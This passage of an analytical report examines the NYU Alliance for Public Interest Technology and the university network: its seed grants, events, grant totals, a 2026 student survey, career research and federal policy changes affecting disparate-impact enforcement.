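Refusal can also hurt some members of a community when members want different things. Hurtado and Sakong found that racial gaps in access to mortgages are smaller with automated underwriting, which suggests that a neighborhood veto on lending software could keep some minority applicants from getting a loan. Other residents might still want the veto because they pay more when lenders use the software. A narrower power, to suspend a system until someone has checked its errors, would be easier to defend. It would have helped in Michigan without requiring anyone to decide whether automation is good or bad in general.

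In October 2025, McIlwain joined a panel at the New York Public Library on AI and the public interest. The event notice, MediaWell's *Understanding AI with Data & Society* (2025), includes the question of how technologies could become more accountable to the communities they affect, but it was published before the event and doesn't give his answer.

### Measuring by race after 2025

Lawsuits are the closest thing to a power of refusal in McIlwain's own record. In a footnote to his testimony, he says he worked with the homeowners' lawyers in the Emigrant case. The homeowners had no say in the loan's design, but they could challenge it afterwards, and a jury agreed with them. The threat of such a suit also gives lenders a reason to do the counting he asks for, because they will want to know about any racial gap they may have to justify.

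Federal policy has since weakened that reason. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In July the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. The consumer bureau's proposal to drop the doctrine followed in November. According to the order, liability for unequal results pushes businesses to consider race when they should treat people as individuals. McIlwain had told Congress nearly the opposite, that designers miss discrimination by ignoring race.

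Lenders can still compare their prices by race under these measures. But a lender that finds a gap and does nothing now has less to fear from federal regulators, and its own figures could help a borrower who sues, so some lenders may decide not to check.

Borrowers can still go to court themselves, but the process can be slow. The Emigrant homeowners filed their suit in 2011, and the appeals lasted until 2026.

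## What have the NYU Alliance and the university network done, and with what results?

The NYU Alliance tries to act earlier than a lawsuit can, by reaching people while they are still studying or planning research. It has done this mostly through small grants and public events, and the university network has done much the same nationally. Both have published plenty about their activities but very little about what participants went on to do.

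### How NYU set up the Alliance

The Alliance opened in early February 2020 with an event to present faculty research. *Tandon is a vital participant in NYU's new Alliance*, an article from NYU's engineering school, credits Mona Sloane with organizing and hosting the event. Speakers discussed technology for disabled people, labor activism and how cities could govern AI. The only two practicing engineers among them, Ludovic Righetti and Julia Stoyanovich, asked for a middle ground between bashing technology and expecting it to solve every problem.

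The article calls the Alliance a "provostial" initiative, meaning it belongs to the provost's office and not to a single school. That probably makes it easier for a law professor and an engineer to work together. In Biometric Update's *NYU launches alliance to promote discussions about biometrics*, McIlwain says he wants to amplify faculty's existing work and make it more visible inside and outside NYU. This makes the Alliance's own results hard to isolate, because an affiliated professor might have done the same research without it.

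The staff of the NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology work within NYU's Center for Faculty Advancement. Meredith Broussard, a journalism professor who studies AI in investigative reporting, is research director. Alexandria Martinez Meier directs strategic initiatives and community engagement. The Alliance also has two practitioners in residence. Katharine Lusk's *Understanding the State of the Field in 2021*, a Boston University study of the network, counted a 15-member steering committee and 69 affiliated faculty. The Alliance now lists about 70 advisers and associates, with more from the law school than from the engineering school.

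McIlwain leads the Alliance and often speaks for it, but his colleagues ran most of its known projects. Sloane organized the launch, led the purchasing roundtables and then led a convention with Matt Statler, who directs business ethics programs at NYU's Stern School. Broussard planned a training institute with Anne Washington, a professor of data policy. McIlwain's part is less visible to outsiders because much of it is getting the provost's office to support other people's work. For the convention, the office provided staff to manage operations.

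### Seed grants and a training institute

The NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology gives small grants for new projects. Under its 2022–23 terms, awards usually ran from $10,000 to $15,000 and could not exceed $25,000. Applicants had to be associates of the Alliance, and their projects had to combine disciplines or involve another school or network member. Recipients could spend the money on student assistants, travel or payments to research participants, but not to pay for their own time.

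A $15,000 grant is enough for a pilot study. At the $60 a person that Richter's team paid for its first data chat, it could cover 100 participants and leave $9,000 for a student assistant. The Alliance asked applicants about prospects for outside funding, so it evidently hoped that some pilots would grow. It did not require a community partner, which is a little surprising given what McIlwain says about affected communities. The program is still active, and the Alliance scheduled a networking event about it for December 2, 2026. There is little public information about what the funded projects achieved.

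Broussard and Washington's institute was more ambitious. NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology's *Public Interest Technology Institute* sets out a plan for 15 early- and mid-career scholars, mostly from groups underrepresented in technology work. They would spend one week learning digital research methods and another planning their own projects, followed by a year of mentoring. The main partner was the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies, which McIlwain founded. Most participants would come from the social sciences and humanities, so the institute would teach technology to people who already studied society. In his talks, McIlwain usually calls for teaching technologists about society.

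Lusk lists the institute among NYU's programs in 2021, so it probably went ahead in some form. Neither source gives attendance or results. The organizers promised a white paper on the lessons they learned, which would be the obvious place to look for both.

### A Better Tech

The best-documented event is A Better Tech, a convention and career fair held online on October 14 and 15, 2021. The New Venture Fund, the charity that handles the network's grants, funded it, according to the NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology's *A Better Tech*. McIlwain gave the opening keynote with Alondra Nelson, then deputy director for science and society at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nelson argued that designers should consider equity from the start and think about who takes part.

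NYU Tandon's *Better tech means a better world* reports 1,000 registrants, around 40 employers and 120 jobs on the job board. About 300 people also volunteered for a hackathon, where teams quickly developed project ideas, including an app to help homeless people find services and a way for users with disabilities to rate a product's accessibility.

NYU Tandon presents these numbers as evidence that the event succeeded. They show that people were interested, and 120 relevant jobs in one place would have been useful to a student who didn't know where to look. But some registrants may not have attended, and NYU doesn't report how many got interviews or jobs. The job board also listed Google, Microsoft, Spotify and TikTok alongside the Algorithmic Justice League and Consumer Reports. Whether a job at TikTok serves the public interest depends on the job, so a count of hires alone wouldn't show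 how many people went into public interest work.

The network later paid for similar fairs elsewhere. New America's *The Public Interest Technology University Network* reports that six universities reached nearly 1,400 students and over 150 employers in October 2023. It doesn't report how many of those students found work.

### The 2026 student survey

In spring 2026 the NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology surveyed 267 students in 18 NYU schools. Its *Bridging Technology and Humanity for a Just Future* compares the results with the 58 public interest technology courses that 15 of the schools already offer. Its main finding is that 63.3% of students hadn't discovered these courses.

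In the published breakdown, 48.3% of students were unaware of the courses and 15.4% were unsure, which adds up to 63.7%, slightly more than the headline figure. The difference is one student in a sample of 267 (170 instead of 169), so it is probably a slip. More importantly, the headline figure counts unsure students as unaware, although just under half definitely didn't know about the courses. The remaining 36.3% knew about them.

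The Alliance doesn't explain how it chose the students or how many it invited. If it recruited them through its own classes or mailing list, the sample would include too many students who already knew about the field, and awareness across NYU would be below 36.3%. The share drawn to nonprofit and social impact careers, 57.3%, may also be too high for the same reason. The sample averages only 15 students per school, too few to show which schools need the most attention.

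Still, this is one of the more useful numbers the Alliance has published, because it is unflattering and the Alliance could repeat the survey in a year to see whether awareness had risen. The published highlights don't cover what students learn from the courses. McIlwain would presumably want to know whether a student who had taken a course would think to compare a lender's offers by race.

### A larger network with fewer grants

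The university network grew quickly at first, from 21 members in March 2019 to 36 in February 2020 and 43 by the summer of 2021. Boston University's *New Report on Growth of Public Interest Technology Initiatives*, the release for Lusk's study, gives 48, and New America counts 63 in 2023. Tech Jobs for Good's *PIT-UN Summit 2024* also lists 63, of which 59 are American and four international, so growth seems to have stopped around then.

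Its main tool was the Network Challenge, an annual grant competition for members. Seven funders, including Ford, Hewlett and Siegel Family Endowment, paid for the first round, according to New America's *$3.1 Million Awarded to Grow Field of Public Interest Technology* (2019). MIT used its grant for a clinic that trains students to help city agencies find weaknesses in their computer security. Princeton planned summer internships at consumer protection agencies. Stanford's program on race and technology, which linked courses to internships with practitioners, was perhaps closest to what McIlwain wants.

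The later totals come from New America's *Public Interest Technology Gets a Boost* (2020), Metro Atlanta CEO's *Georgia State University Receives Grant to Expand Public Interest Technology* (2021), a call for proposals by PIT-UN (2023) and New America's page on the network:

| Year | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27 | $3.1 million | $115,000 |
| 2020 | 25 | nearly $4 million | nearly $160,000 |
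| 2021 | 31 | $3.61 million | $116,000 |
| 2022 | 18 | $2.3 million | $128,000 |
| 2024 | 10 | just under $1 million | just under $100,000 |

The table has no row for 2023. PIT-UN's funding page lists 18 grants and $2.3 million for that year, but the 2023 call for proposals gives the same figures for 2022, so both probably describe the same round. The funding page also gives a higher count for 2024 than the table, with 13 projects and just over $1.3 million. Perhaps the network added three awards later. The average award is about $100,000 either way.

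The average grant changed fairly little except in 2020, so the network mostly saved money by making fewer grants. Meanwhile, its membership grew. All 21 founding members won funding in 2019, and 24 members did in 2021. In 2024 there were at most 13 projects for 63 members. Some grants reach several institutions, though. In 2022, 43 institutions took part in the 18 winning proposals.

As of April 2026, the same funding page listed no Network Challenge after 2024. The recent awards it described were much smaller and funded career fairs and hackathons. For the 2025 hackathons, PIT-UN (2024) offered $100,000 in total and expected to support three to five. Each would receive roughly $20,000 to $33,000, which might pay for a good event but not a new clinic.

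In its 2026 call, PIT-UN renames the hackathons "PITathons" and gives no total budget. It asks for "community authorship" and warns organizers against assuming that technology is the right response to a problem or treating a political problem as one of data or efficiency. This is close to McIlwain's advice, though a short event gives residents little continuing control over what the students design.

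In Bridgespan's *Public Interest Technology in the Age of AI* (2026), Joshua Elder, who runs grantmaking at Siegel Family Endowment, says funders encouraged universities to collaborate by attaching money to joint projects. He says this worked but "wasn't sustainable", and he now wants collaboration to continue when the grants end. Signs of this problem were already visible in Lusk's study. In 2021, 73% of the members who responded used network money for this work, more than used any other source, and 69% named lack of funding as one of their two biggest hurdles.

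The network is still running. PIT-UN accepted membership applications in February 2026, though its membership page doesn't list the current number of members. On its home page, PIT-UN announced a summit in Los Angeles on October 14, 2026, during the city's tech week, for people from universities, government, civil society and industry.

### What did the activity lead to?

Lusk's study is the most thorough look at the network so far. In June and July 2021 her team surveyed representatives of member universities, and 42 of 43 institutions responded. The team also searched public web pages and found more than 1,300 related programs, centers, clubs and other resources.

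Only 28 of the 1,300 used the term "public interest technology", and the count includes data science degrees, law clinics and student clubs, some of which may have been inactive. Many would surely exist without the network. The study was meant as a baseline, so a second count using the same rules could show growth, but not how much of it the network had caused.

Some of the survey answers were not flattering:

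- Only 10% strongly agreed that their institution does a good job of attracting underrepresented minority students to science and engineering.
- Half strongly agreed that their institution encourages private sector careers, but fewer than 40% strongly agreed about public sector careers.
- 17% strongly agreed that their institution does a good job of enabling teaching across disciplines.

These are opinions, and the network paid for the study. But the respondents had reason to make their own universities look good, so the low marks are more believable.

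The results on race matter most for McIlwain's argument. Among the members, 71% called racial or social justice a main focus of their courses and programs. Lusk's team found only three programs with "race" or "racism" in the name, and only one minor, at Cal Poly, that combined race with technology. Lusk acknowledges that a course can cover redlining without mentioning race in its title. But an employer reading a graduate's transcript would seldom see that the graduate had studied such topics.

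None of these figures shows where graduates work or whether communities are better off. In 2020 NYU Tandon reported that the Alliance would assess the training and careers of its students and graduates, but no such assessment seems to be public. PIT-UN's *Our Impact* features Lusk's 2021 study, interviews about policy by the researcher Jasmine McNealy, and a 2025 workshop on tenure, but it has no figures on graduates' jobs or benefits to residents. The tenure workshop suggests that universities still haven't solved one of the problems Soley described.

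The network may have better evidence than it publishes. Its grant rules require a final report of up to ten pages on goals, results and difficulties, and publishing those reports would cost very little. Readers would still need to interpret them carefully. For example, MIT could count the cities its clinic had advised, but residents benefit only if those cities then fix the weaknesses the clinic found.

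A course may get credit for careers its students had already chosen. Suppose 12 of the 30 students in a new course go on to work for governments or charities. If 10 of them had already decided to do so, the course changed very little. The network could roughly estimate the course's effect by comparing those 30 with similar students who applied but didn't get a place.

### Is there a career at the end of it?

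Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers (2025), in *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community*, asked people who already had such careers. In 2021 Mallory Knodel interviewed 11 senior figures with at least ten years in the field. In August 2023 the researchers discussed the findings with 20 leading practitioners, eight of whom Knodel had already interviewed. They recruited participants through the professional network of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Washington nonprofit that ran the study, and then through the interviewees' contacts.

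The interviewees said that outsiders don't understand their work, and one said people "have no clue that this role exists". Several had built careers without a standard path, and one said there was still no good model for what to study or where to go afterwards. A nonprofit may hire a single technologist, who has no colleague to learn from. Larger organizations often put their technologists in a separate team, away from the people who decide policy. The Center had done this too, but moved its technologists into its policy teams during the study.

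An interviewee thought it easier to teach an activist about technology than "to put a heart into an engineer". Some people at the roundtable agreed, because they had seen engineers do harm when put in charge of social problems such as refugee services. Others found the remark inaccurate and insulting. McIlwain's program is based on the assumption that the remark is wrong about at least a good number of engineers.

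The study is weaker because Knodel and colleagues, as they acknowledge, interviewed nobody who had tried to enter the field and failed, or who had left it early. They treat new university programs and NYU's career fair as progress, but they didn't track any students. They call for clearer career paths and more money from foundations, which is reasonable, though people in the field would naturally favor both.

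Other research leaves the same gap. Beeck Center (2021), a Georgetown University group, surveyed nearly 200 practitioners but warned that the sample might not represent the field. Chambers (2025), in *Beyond Big Tech*, found it unclear which roles are emerging in nonprofits, who fills them and what their work achieves. Adebukola (2026), in *Diversity in Early-Career Tech Policy Roles*, describes an earlier study for the advocacy group Public Knowledge. According to that study, narrow hiring networks, exclusionary job descriptions and unequal pay keep people out. A university course can do little about these barriers, though a career fair might help with narrow hiring networks.

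The federal government had been a supporter and an employer. New America's *Executive Branch Announces $100M in New Funding for Public Interest Technology* describes a White House fact sheet that included new commitments to the Network Challenge. The General Services Administration, which runs federal buildings and purchasing, advertised jobs at A Better Tech.

In early 2025, the Trump administration turned the U.S. Digital Service, a White House team of technologists, into the U.S. DOGE Service, and the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house software consultancy. Both had been among the best-known ways for engineers to enter public service. New graduates now probably face fewer federal openings and more competition from experienced people who lost their jobs. However, there is no good data on where the former staff went or how many students changed their plans.

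Funders' aims have shifted too. Elder told Bridgespan that the early emphasis was on getting technologists into government and nonprofits, and that generative AI has since made people see technology as an issue for the whole of society. The change is sensible, but it gives the network a goal that is much harder to measure than jobs.
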